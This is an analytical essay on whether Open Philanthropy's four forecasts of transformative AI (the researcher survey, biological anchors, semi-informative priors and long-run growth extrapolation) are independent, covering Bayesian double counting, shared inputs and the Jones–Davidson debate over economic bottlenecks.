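# Whether long-run growth evidence is independent of other forecasts of transformative AI

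## The four forecasts and what it means for them to be independent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published several long reports on when transformative AI might arrive. It wanted to know how much of its money to spend on reducing risks from advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, its co-CEO, drew the reports together in a series of essays and concluded that transformative AI would probably arrive this century.

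Four lines of evidence supported that conclusion: a survey of AI researchers, a comparison between the training of AI systems and the computation in brains ("biological anchors"), an estimate that uses almost no information about AI ("semi-informative priors"), and the long-run record of economic growth. Their rough agreement justifies far more confidence if they are independent than if they are one argument made in four ways, and the two situations can look identical from the outside. The growth record is the most interesting case because it seems to depend least on opinions about AI. It consists of estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE.

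Karnofsky relied on the number of lines of evidence. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky listed biological anchors, expert surveys and extrapolations of growth as all pointing to this century. He described his view as "based on numerous angles" and could not see how anyone would arrive at a probability below about one third.

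### The table of 2021

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) states the case most fully, in a summary table. The version below keeps the table's four lines, adds the event each one forecasts, and puts his overall estimate in the last row.

| Line | Event | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
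| Biological anchors | Transformative AI | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Long-run growth | World economy growing more than 30% a year | no probability; projected for 2043–2065 | | |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Transformative AI | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The survey forecast comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. Each respondent gave either the probability of the event by three given years or the years by which its probability would reach three given levels. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% nine years after the 2016 survey and 50% after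 45 years, around 2061.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, developed the biological anchors forecast. She estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer. She supposed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times that size, and extrapolated from existing AI systems to the cost of training it. In *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, Karnofsky gives the cost of the most demanding version as something like a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. Cotra then projected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets to estimate when a budget would cover the cost. She uses the date at which the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the date at which the AI arrives, as she told Filan (2021) in the podcast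 interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Her estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so the percentages in the table average over very different possibilities.

By contrast, her colleague Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, set aside nearly everything known about how AI works and used only how long people had been trying, how much effort and computation they had put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next attempt succeeds after N failures in N attempts is 1/(N + 2). If each year since the field's founding conference in 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and the chance for the following year was 1/67, or about 1.5%. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the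 founders, using the same rule, would have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year. To avoid this, Davidson based the initial chance on the track record of other ambitious technologies. He also tried counting attempts by research effort and by computation. His estimates of the chance of success range from 1% to 18% by 2036 and from 5% to 35% by 2100.

The growth line goes back to another colleague, David Roodman. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. In the model, a larger economy grows faster, and when Roodman ran it forward, output became infinite in a median year of 2047. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the same model to date a more plausible milestone, the first year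 of growth above 30%. The median is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's "2043–2065" appears to join the median to the top of that range, which would leave out the earlier half of the projection. These dates are for an economic event, and Roodman's paper discusses AI only as the most likely cause if growth does take off.

### What Karnofsky did with the four lines

Karnofsky's table lists only the survey and biological anchors as probability estimates. He put semi-informative priors and growth under "burden of proof", together with two rows on other reasons for doubt: few centuries can be the most important one, and people have overhyped AI before. He explains the phrase in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* Someone who finds a claim too wild to believe usually has a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable from the outset, and this starting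 probability determines how much evidence they would need to change their mind. He offered the growth projection as a perspective on that starting probability and explicitly declined to use it as his main forecast.

Davidson had used his growth research for the same purpose. He treated Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 as an extraordinary claim and asked whether economics refuted it. Strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out the arrival before then of AI that multiplies growth tenfold. He found no such reasons. This removes an objection to Cotra's estimate, which is weaker support than a second estimate that agreed with it.

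Karnofsky classed two lines of evidence as probability estimates and relied mostly on one of them, biological anchors. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he calls the survey consistent with his view but "potentially not very informative". He explains his own figures in a later essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford even absurdly large training runs, so he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof.

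In 2021, Karnofsky took one forecast, adjusted it by judgment, and checked it against the rest, so it would be unfair to accuse him of multiplying four independent arguments together. The 2022 email is looser. It lists the growth extrapolations alongside biological anchors and the surveys, ahead of the "other angles" that only answer the burden of proof. A reader of the email could easily count growth as further evidence for transformative AI this century.

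### Four events

The lines also forecast different things, so that agreement between their dates need not be agreement about the future.

- **High-level machine intelligence**, the event in the survey, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Transformative AI**, in Cotra's sense, is AI that could raise world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. She considers this slightly broader than AGI. For instance, a collection of specialised systems might manage it together.
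- **AGI**, in Davidson's sense, is one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. Physical work is not part of the definition.
- **Explosive growth** is growth of GWP above 30% a year, from any cause.

Karnofsky had yet another event in mind, AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He conceded in a footnote to the table that giving one set of probabilities was a simplification. He argued that the events in the table are at least as demanding as his own, so its probabilities should, if anything, be too low for his event.

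Machines that outdo people at every task can do every cognitive task, so a consistent forecaster must expect the survey's event no earlier than AGI. Yet the surveyed researchers gave that harder event about a 70% chance by 2100, while Davidson gave AGI 20%, so their views differ more than the table suggests. The survey and biological anchors also differ more than their 50% dates (about 2061 and 2055) suggest. Cotra thought a model somewhat less capable than a human could be transformative, so on a strict reading the researchers were more optimistic than she was.

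Respondents may not have read the question strictly. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is logically close to the main question, but the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. The 77-year difference from a change of wording is far larger than the gap between the survey and biological anchors.

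Of the four forecasts, the one about growth is the furthest removed from AGI. AGI might arrive without explosive growth if a few tasks that machines cannot do hold back everything else, and explosive growth might in principle have some other cause. Using evidence about one to forecast the other therefore requires a further judgment about how likely they are to occur together.

### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

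The reason independence matters so much is arithmetical. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The *odds* are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% is odds of 4 and 20% is odds of 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three:

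odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to a rumour that a finance minister has resigned. A newspaper then reports the resignation. The reader judges that such a report is four times as probable if the minister has resigned as if the minister has not, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. If a second newspaper, with its own reporter at the ministry, also carries the story, the odds quadruple again to 4, a probability of 80%.

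Now suppose that both newspapers printed the same report from a wire service. Once the first has run the story, the second would run it whether or not it was true, so the second story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. Multiplying by 4 again would be *double counting*, which means updating twice on the same evidence because it arrives by two routes. The error grows with the number of newspapers. Four newspapers, each with its own reporter, would bring the odds to 64, or more than 98%, while four that printed the same wire report would leave the odds at 1.

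The condition for multiplying is *conditional independence*. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the claim is given, learning one tells you nothing about the other. The words "once the truth is given" are essential. Good newspapers agree with one another more often than chance would have it, because they are all following the same events, and nobody should hold this against them. The trouble begins when they would agree even in error. In general the likelihood ratio for the second report has to take the first as already known:

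P(second report | claim true, first report) ÷ P(second report | claim false, first report)

The ratio is still 4 with separate reporters and 1 with a shared wire report. If the second newspaper made one telephone call before printing the wire story, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the reader's probability from 50% to 60%. Dependence is a matter of degree, so a forecast that overlaps with another can still add some evidence.

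### Three kinds of dependence

Calling two forecasts "not independent" may mean that they share inputs, that they share errors, or that one was the starting point for the other. These problems need different remedies.

A *shared input*, like the wire report, is a number, dataset, model or assumption that both forecasts use. For example, Cotra's method relies on computation, and so does one of Davidson's ways of counting attempts at AGI. A shared input matters more when it is more uncertain and when changing it would move the results further. Two forecasts that both use the date of the 1956 conference lose almost no independence, since nobody doubts the date, but they would largely be one forecast if they both relied on the same disputed guess about the brain.

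A *shared error* is a mistake that pushes several forecasts in the same direction, even if they have no figures in common. Cotra acknowledged that a shortage of suitable training data could delay transformative AI even after the computation became affordable. A researcher answering a survey could underrate the same obstacle without having read her report. Because tracing citations will not reveal this kind of dependence, detecting it requires some knowledge of how the forecasters think, or a record of past forecasts that shows whether they tend to err in the same direction.

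The remaining kind of dependence, in which one forecast uses others as inputs, is easy to overlook because it can be good practice. Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives a probability of at least 10% that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He gets there roughly by multiplying two judgments: more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time, and more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. To support the first, he cites Cotra's 80%, his own 20% from semi-informative priors, and the survey by Grace and colleagues. This is a legitimate way to forecast growth, but anyone who used the 10% as fresh evidence that AI is coming would be counting those three forecasts twice. Similarly, Karnofsky's own estimate of two thirds by 2100 rests largely on biological anchors, so treating it as a separate opinion from Cotra's 80% would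 count her report twice.

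## What the growth record can say about when AI arrives

Before combining the growth record with other forecasts, forecasters have to decide what it is evidence for. Its estimates of past output are not about computers, so any conclusion about AI depends on an argument that connects economic growth to AI.

### Roodman's extrapolation

Roodman's preferred series of world output starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Early doublings of output took thousands of years, while the latest took 19 years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so growth over this period was faster than exponential.

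In simplified form, Roodman's model is:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is GWP, s is a constant, and δ is mostly the slow loss of productive capacity. B, the scale effect, is how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by about 2^0.55, or 1.46. The random shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and let him simulate thousands of alternative histories and assign probabilities to dates.

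A quantity whose growth rate rises with its size will reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and jokingly predicted that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and population growth had halved from its 1968 peak well before then. Economic output has stayed closer to its curve than population has. Roodman's median estimate for when output would reach infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast.

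Roodman posted the technical paper to a public archive in May 2026, but this adds no evidence because the paper's text is still dated June 2020, its data end in 2019 and its median is still 2047.

The 16-year margin is valid only if the model has the right form. Starting the series a million years ago, or using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, can move the median to 2041 or 2060. More worryingly, one of Roodman's robustness checks stops the data in 2000 and gives a median of 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data moved the median date of the explosion back by 16 years.

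If we leave out the shocks and δ, the time remaining until the explosion is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate). The fitted model puts growth in 2020 at about 7%, which gives 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.07) = 26 years, or 2046. But the world economy was growing at about 3%, which gives 61 years, or 2081. When Davidson changed the model to start from the actual growth rate, his median for the first year of growth above 30% moved from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widened to 2035–2870. Roodman's date thus depends on the economy jumping back to a curve that it has been below for decades.

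### Why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a machine. Economists who study long-run growth often trace its acceleration to this fact, and Roodman illustrates it with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles too, both copies become twice as productive and output is 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. With every input tripled, output rises ninefold to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the previous generation.

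The example requires output to feed back into every input, including the number of people. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this loop to around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. From then on, more output raised incomes instead of population, and growth at the economic frontier settled at a roughly constant rate. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop. An economy can use its output to build more AI systems, much as it once used it to feed more people, and those systems would produce more ideas.

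The best historical support for this explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases are few, and the larger landmasses had other advantages. Most papers on the subject instead explain the acceleration by a single structural change that raised growth once, around the industrial revolution, such as production ceasing to depend mainly on land. Roodman's own results lend this some support. When he fits his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The ancient figures are too poor to settle the matter, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly flat between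 5000 BCE and 1500. If the acceleration was a single event, there is less reason to expect AI to repeat it.

### The growth record as a date for AI

The growth projection pointed to the 2040s and Cotra's even-odds date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, but the projection counts as a second forecast of AI only if we assume that AI is what will restart the acceleration in growth. Davidson nearly accepts this assumption. He puts the chance of explosive growth this century without advanced AI at 2%, though he thinks 5–10% would also be reasonable, since something else might multiply the number of minds at work. His main example is computer emulation of human brains.

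However, his reason for the premise undermines the date. Roodman's curve assumes that the feedback loop between output and population never broke. If it broke around 1880 and acceleration will resume when AI repairs it, predicting when that will happen requires a forecast of AI. Davidson says explicitly that projecting GWP is in that case "closely entangled with forecasting the development of advanced AI". He suggests that someone who expects AI to have no effect on growth for another three decades should move his 2082 median to about 2110.

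A reader who rejects Davidson's explanation can still accept Roodman's date, but then has little reason to connect it with AI. Someone who is unsure why growth accelerated might give the old trend a 10% chance of resuming by mid-century, and reason that AI would probably be the cause if it did. This is a coherent way to use the growth record as a forecast, but it can contribute at most ten percentage points to the probability of AI by then. It adds nothing for anyone who, for other reasons, already gives AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by that date.

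### The growth record as a prior

A more modest use of the record is to show that large changes in growth should not be dismissed. World growth rose from about 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years, and from 0.3% to 3% within a few hundred. An economist who ruled out any rate beyond past experience would have been wrong both times. Davidson uses the term "ignorance story" for the argument that if we do not understand why growth rose before, we should not be confident that it will never do so again. The argument gives no date and is not specific to AI. It supports assigning some probability to another large rise, but there are too few past episodes to determine how much.

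In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones objects to measuring increases in growth as ratios. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if growth was 0.03% for much of history, the rise was a hundredfold, and if growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. An infinite ratio would not be a precedent for infinite growth. Jones says the evidence firmly supports a past rise of about three percentage points, which is far less than a rise of nearly thirty.

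Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 debating whether growth could ever reach 3%. The one who counted in ratios would have kept the possibility open, while the one who counted in percentage points would have wrongly dismissed it. The example shows that Jones's method can fail, but it relies on hindsight. If the same debate had taken place in 1900, the cautious economist would have looked right for more than a century. The record justifies an open mind about explosive growth, but not much more.

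### The growth record as a reply to an objection

Davidson's own purpose was to answer the economic objection to Cotra's 80%, and the effect of answering it is easy to calculate. Let b be the probability that economics rules out transformative AI this century, and let p be the probability of transformative AI if economics does not rule it out. In the first case the probability is zero, so overall:

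probability of transformative AI = b × 0 + (1 − b) × p = (1 − b)p

Suppose a reader accepts 80% as p but puts b, the probability that economics rules out the outcome, at 50%. The reader's overall probability is 0.5 × 80%, or 40%. If the reader lowers b to 20% after reading Davidson's report, the result rises to 0.8 × 80%, or 64%, which is a large change given that the report contains no new information about AI.

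However, even if b falls to zero, the reader only gets back to 80%. Independent evidence for transformative AI could raise the probability above that. For example, a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the odds from 4 to 8, a probability of 89%. Answering the objection can only restore confidence in Cotra's forecast, and it changes nothing for someone who never took the objection seriously.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the published forecast already includes an allowance for b. Suppose a forecaster thinks the technical case warrants 80%, takes 20% off for economic doubts, and publishes 64%. A reader who mistakes the 64% for p and applies the same discount again gets 51%. A reader impressed by Davidson's reply might make the opposite mistake and raise the published figure as if it still included the old 50% doubt. Lowering b from 50% to 20% multiplies a forecast by 0.8 ÷ 0.5,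 or 1.6, which would turn 64% into 102%. That result is obviously impossible, but with smaller numbers the double counting would go unnoticed.

### How large the economic doubt should be

The most obvious reason for a high b is that growth in the leading economies has been steady. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and Davidson sees very little sign of acceleration at the frontier after 1900. The frontier economies became ten to fifteen times larger over that time. If their growth rate responded to size as strongly as Roodman estimates for the world, it would have roughly quadrupled. It did not rise, even though these countries devoted a growing share of their resources to research.

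Experts on growth expect it to continue at roughly its recent rate. In a 2018 survey by Christensen, which Davidson considers the most thorough of its kind, their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none of them thought there was a one-in-ten chance of more than 6%. The survey is slightly weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems, because the experts were forecasting the average over the whole period. Seventy years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% would average only about 5%. The experts were also not prompted to think about AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Still, a normal curve fitted to their answers puts the probability of explosive growth far below 1%, and Davidson calls this the most compelling evidence for the conventional view.

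Davidson replies that we should expect steady growth while the loop is broken, so steady growth is weak evidence about what would happen if AI closed it. He adds that economic theory gives surprisingly little reason to expect steady growth to last. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value. Otherwise it speeds up or dies away. The best explanation he found attributes the last century's steady growth to a steadily growing population, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. He puts the probability at about 40% that growth slows this century, 30% that it becomes explosive and 25% that it stays in its recent range. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who simply assumes recent growth will continue, but it depends on demography being what stopped the acceleration. Davidson allows that ideas may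 instead have become much harder to find in the twentieth century.

Jones disputes a different part of the argument. He considers growth of 30% "very unlikely" even with very advanced AI, because the economy is limited by whatever it is still bad at. Farming once made up about half of American output. It is now so productive that in 2018 one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but it makes up only a couple of per cent of GDP, because when something becomes abundant its price collapses. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades without any acceleration in the economy as a whole. Self-driving cars would save the labour of driving, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research has similar limits, since an AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for people to build one.

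The exchange between Jones and Davidson produced one disagreement that can be put in numbers. Jones calculated that if AI took over half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he understood to be a standard value for the same model, got a fourfold increase. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well a surplus from some tasks can make up for a shortage in others. When σ is below 1 and machines become infinitely productive at a share a of tasks, output is multiplied by:

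(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Davidson's σ is 2/3. With a at one half, this gives 2 squared, or 4. Jones's 50% corresponds to a σ of about 0.37.

The gap greatly affects how much automation explosive growth would require. Davidson assigns his 30% probability to more than ten years of annual growth above 30%, which would multiply income about fourteenfold. On his value of σ, machines would have to become infinitely productive at about 73% of tasks to achieve that without other sources of growth. On the value implied by Jones's figure, they would have to do so at about 99%. Explosive growth could therefore occur on Davidson's value even if quite a few tasks resisted automation, but on Jones's almost any such task would prevent it.

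Davidson concedes that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were confined to services. He expects capable AI to move on to new things people want, such as much longer lives, or to direct robots in construction and manufacturing. Jones also predicts political resistance from displaced doctors, lawyers and public employees. Davidson thinks this could cause serious delay but not a permanent block, because a single region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the rest. By the end, Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, but doesn't say how plausible. Neither had data that could settle the point, since no economy has ever automated most of its tasks within a few years. A reader could defensibly set b anywhere from Davidson's figure, which works out at about 40%, to much higher.

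### Why the answer depends on the event

Davidson's 40% comes from an appendix to his report in which he separates the arrival of AI from its effect on growth. He first asks whether a "virtual worker", an AI able to do anything that a top human employee could do remotely, will exist by 2080, early enough for growth to reach 30% by the end of the century. He says 45%. He then asks whether such AI would cause explosive growth. He gives 80% to its having a strong tendency to do so and 75% to no unforeseen bottleneck getting in the way, which multiply to 60%. Adding the 2% chance of explosive growth without it:

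0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

He rounds this figure to 30%. He warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and he considers only the "at least 10%" in the main text robust.

Suppose that Jones persuaded him to cut the 60% to 20%. The probability of explosive growth would fall from 28% to 10%, but the 45% for the virtual worker would not change. Growth theory is about what AI would do to the economy. It has hardly any bearing on when a machine will be able to write software or run a laboratory as well as a person, except perhaps that the prospect of enormous returns attracts investment in AI.

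If growth were guaranteed to stay below 30% for the rest of the century, Bayes' rule on Davidson's figures would reduce the probability of the virtual worker from 45% to 25%, not to zero, because such AI might well arrive and run into bottlenecks. The same guarantee would reduce the probability of transformative AI to zero if that term means AI that actually multiplies growth tenfold. The objection that Davidson set out to answer is therefore serious for forecasts of AI defined by its economic effect, but far weaker for forecasts of AGI or the event in the survey of AI researchers, both of which depend on what machines can do and at what cost.

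Cotra's definition of transformative AI refers to growth, but her method estimates only when training it will become affordable. In the appendix, Davidson treats her probabilities as estimates of when capable AI will arrive, then multiplies them by his 60%. If her 80% by 2100 already allowed for bottlenecks in the economy, he has discounted for them a second time. If it covers only capability, it is too high for the event she defined, and Davidson's 60% would reduce it to 48%. Anyone who combines her forecast with the growth evidence has to choose one of these readings and use it consistently.

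## Which inputs the forecasts share

Citations don't reliably show which inputs forecasts share, because forecasters may cite work they don't use, or use the same figure as someone they don't cite. A more reliable method is to list each forecast's inputs and mark those that appear on more than one list. We can then test how much a shared input matters by changing or removing it and recalculating the forecasts.

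The survey of AI researchers uses only 352 people's answers and the curves fitted to them. Roodman's growth projection uses a series of GWP estimates and a growth model. Cotra's biological anchors forecast uses estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, evidence on how the computation needed for training grows with model size, and forecasts of hardware prices, algorithms and spending. The strongest link between any two of the four forecasts is between Davidson's semi-informative prior and Cotra's forecast, even though Davidson meant to ignore nearly everything known about how AI works.

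### How the semi-informative prior works

Like Laplace's rule, Davidson's method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. His most important choice is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. He also has to decide when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. He controls the speed through the number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that he adds to the record before the first real trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures:

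chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of research fail, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers far too large a drop, because 50 failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance. With ten it falls only to 1/105, which he considers too small a drop. He uses one virtual success for most of his results.

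Davidson drew on four comparisons to choose the first-trial probability. He puts most trust in the comparison with technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and makes some allowance for having picked successes. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance within its first 100 years, which he regards as conservative by this standard. About one in 170 unsolved notable mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, which suggests a higher probability, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The other two comparisons set upper limits. One limit is 1/100, because if every ambitious technology under development in 2020 had a higher yearly chance of success, we should expect implausibly many to succeed within a short time. A similar argument from past transformative events gives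 a limit of 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The rest is arithmetic. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials is:

m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

If each calendar year from 1956 is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 trials remained before the end of 2036. The chance is therefore 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so anyone who reaches a very low figure by this method must have started with one. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1.5% by 2036, and 1/100 gives 8.9%. (Epoch AI's guide to the method gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%, apparently confusing it with the resulting chance by 2036.)

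Other changes to the model matter less. The model unrealistically gives AGI a better chance in 1957 than in any later year, so Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires success at several separate tasks, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred. Starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible lowered the estimate to 3.2%.

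### Three definitions of a trial

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because AI research grew much faster than most fields. In Davidson's second definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same result under both definitions. He assumed AI research was growing about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years ahead become about 40, which gives 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

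The remaining definition counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system as a trial. This quantity was growing much faster than the number of researchers, and using it raises the central estimate for 2036 to 15%. To calculate that estimate, Davidson needed to know how fast computation had grown, how fast it would grow up to 2036, and how likely each increase was to produce AGI, and he relied on his colleagues for most of this.

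### What the computation estimate takes from Cotra and Carlsmith

Davidson took his hardware prices from Cotra's draft report. By her figures, the price of a given amount of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and he adopted her tentative projection that it would fall by another two by 2036. He considered two levels of spending on the largest training run of 2036: $100 million, a conservative figure, and $100 billion, the high end of Cotra's forecast. For comparison, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest training run up to September 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million.

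One of his methods for setting the first-trial probability uses no biology. It assumes that doubling total research effort brings AGI closer by the same amount as doubling computation five times. Researchers at OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, 44-fold in seven years. This was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation, while total research effort doubled roughly once. The method gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 with conservative spending and 13% with high spending.

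His other methods start from the brain. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had written a report with a median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for matching the human brain. Davidson multiplied this by the roughly 10^9 seconds in 30 years to get 10^24 FLOP for all the computation a person's brain does while growing up. Two weeks of brain activity, or about 10^6 seconds, comes to 10^21 FLOP. He treated this as the least computation that could produce AGI, since developers would have to run a system of that size for at least two weeks to find its faults. He also took Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution.

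He combined these figures in three ways:

- In the lifetime version, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 FLOP, and the trials start in 1956. The chance by 2036 is 12%.
- In the evolutionary version, AGI is impossible below 10^21 FLOP and has a 50% chance by 10^41. The chance by 2036 is 17–18%.
- The last version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, and reserves 20% for larger amounts. The chance by 2036 is 22%.

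If each tenfold increase in computation counts as one unit, the halfway point in the evolutionary version is 20 units above the minimum. GPT-3 had already covered 2.5 of those units without producing AGI, and conservative spending would add 3.3 by 2036. The formula gives 3.3 ÷ (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. High spending would add 6.3 units, which raises the chance to 22%. The evolutionary version gives a higher result than the lifetime version even though it assumes AGI is far harder to build. Under its assumptions, nobody could have succeeded until very recently, so the decades of failure barely lower the estimate. Davidson averaged the three biological versions with the ImageNet method to reach his 15%.

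Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation can also affect a result that appears to depend only on the number of researchers. Davidson sometimes starts counting trials in 2000 instead of 1956, because 2000 was roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines capable of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second. With the later start, the central estimate based on researcher-years rises from 8% to 10%.

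Davidson lists estimates of the computation needed for AGI among the evidence to exclude, and he acknowledges that the biological part "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He kept it because its results were similar to those of his other methods, which he thought made his findings more robust. That is reasonable within his own report, but including the biological part makes his estimate less useful as a check on Cotra's.

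### The prior without the borrowed figures

The table below shows what happens to Davidson's forecast for 2036 when we remove the biological hypotheses, and then all the computation trials.

| | Computation trials | Plain average of the definitions | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the biological hypotheses | 15% | 9% | 7.4% |
| Without the biological hypotheses | 11% | just under 8% | 5.8% |
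| Without computation trials | not applicable | 6% | 5.1% |

The plain averages use central estimates of 4% for calendar years and 8% for researcher-years. The 11% comes from one of Davidson's tables. A footnote in his report gives 9.5% for the same quantity, and using that figure would lower the middle average to about 7%.

The weighted estimates are recalculated using the method behind Davidson's published figure of 8%. He gave each definition of a trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Of the 30 points for computation, 25 went to the lifetime and evolutionary versions. He then reduced the weight of each version, with larger reductions for those that implied a higher probability of AGI by 2020. That probability was about one half for the lifetime version. With his inputs, the recalculation gives 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that he rounds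 to 8%. Moving all 30 points for computation to the ImageNet method gives 5.8%, and dividing them equally between calendar years and researcher-years gives 5.1%.

The borrowed figures account for about a third of the 2036 forecast, but less of the 2100 forecast. If the growth of AI research slows to 4.3% a year after 2036, as Davidson assumed, the version without computation gives roughly 16–17% by 2100, compared with his published 20%.

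Removing only the biological hypotheses is an incomplete test, because the 11% still depends on Cotra's hardware prices and spending forecast. It also depends on the unquantified assumption that larger training runs are a main driver of progress in AI. As Epoch AI points out, computation trials imply this claim, which is central to biological anchors. The version without any computation trials is therefore the better one to compare with Cotra's forecast.

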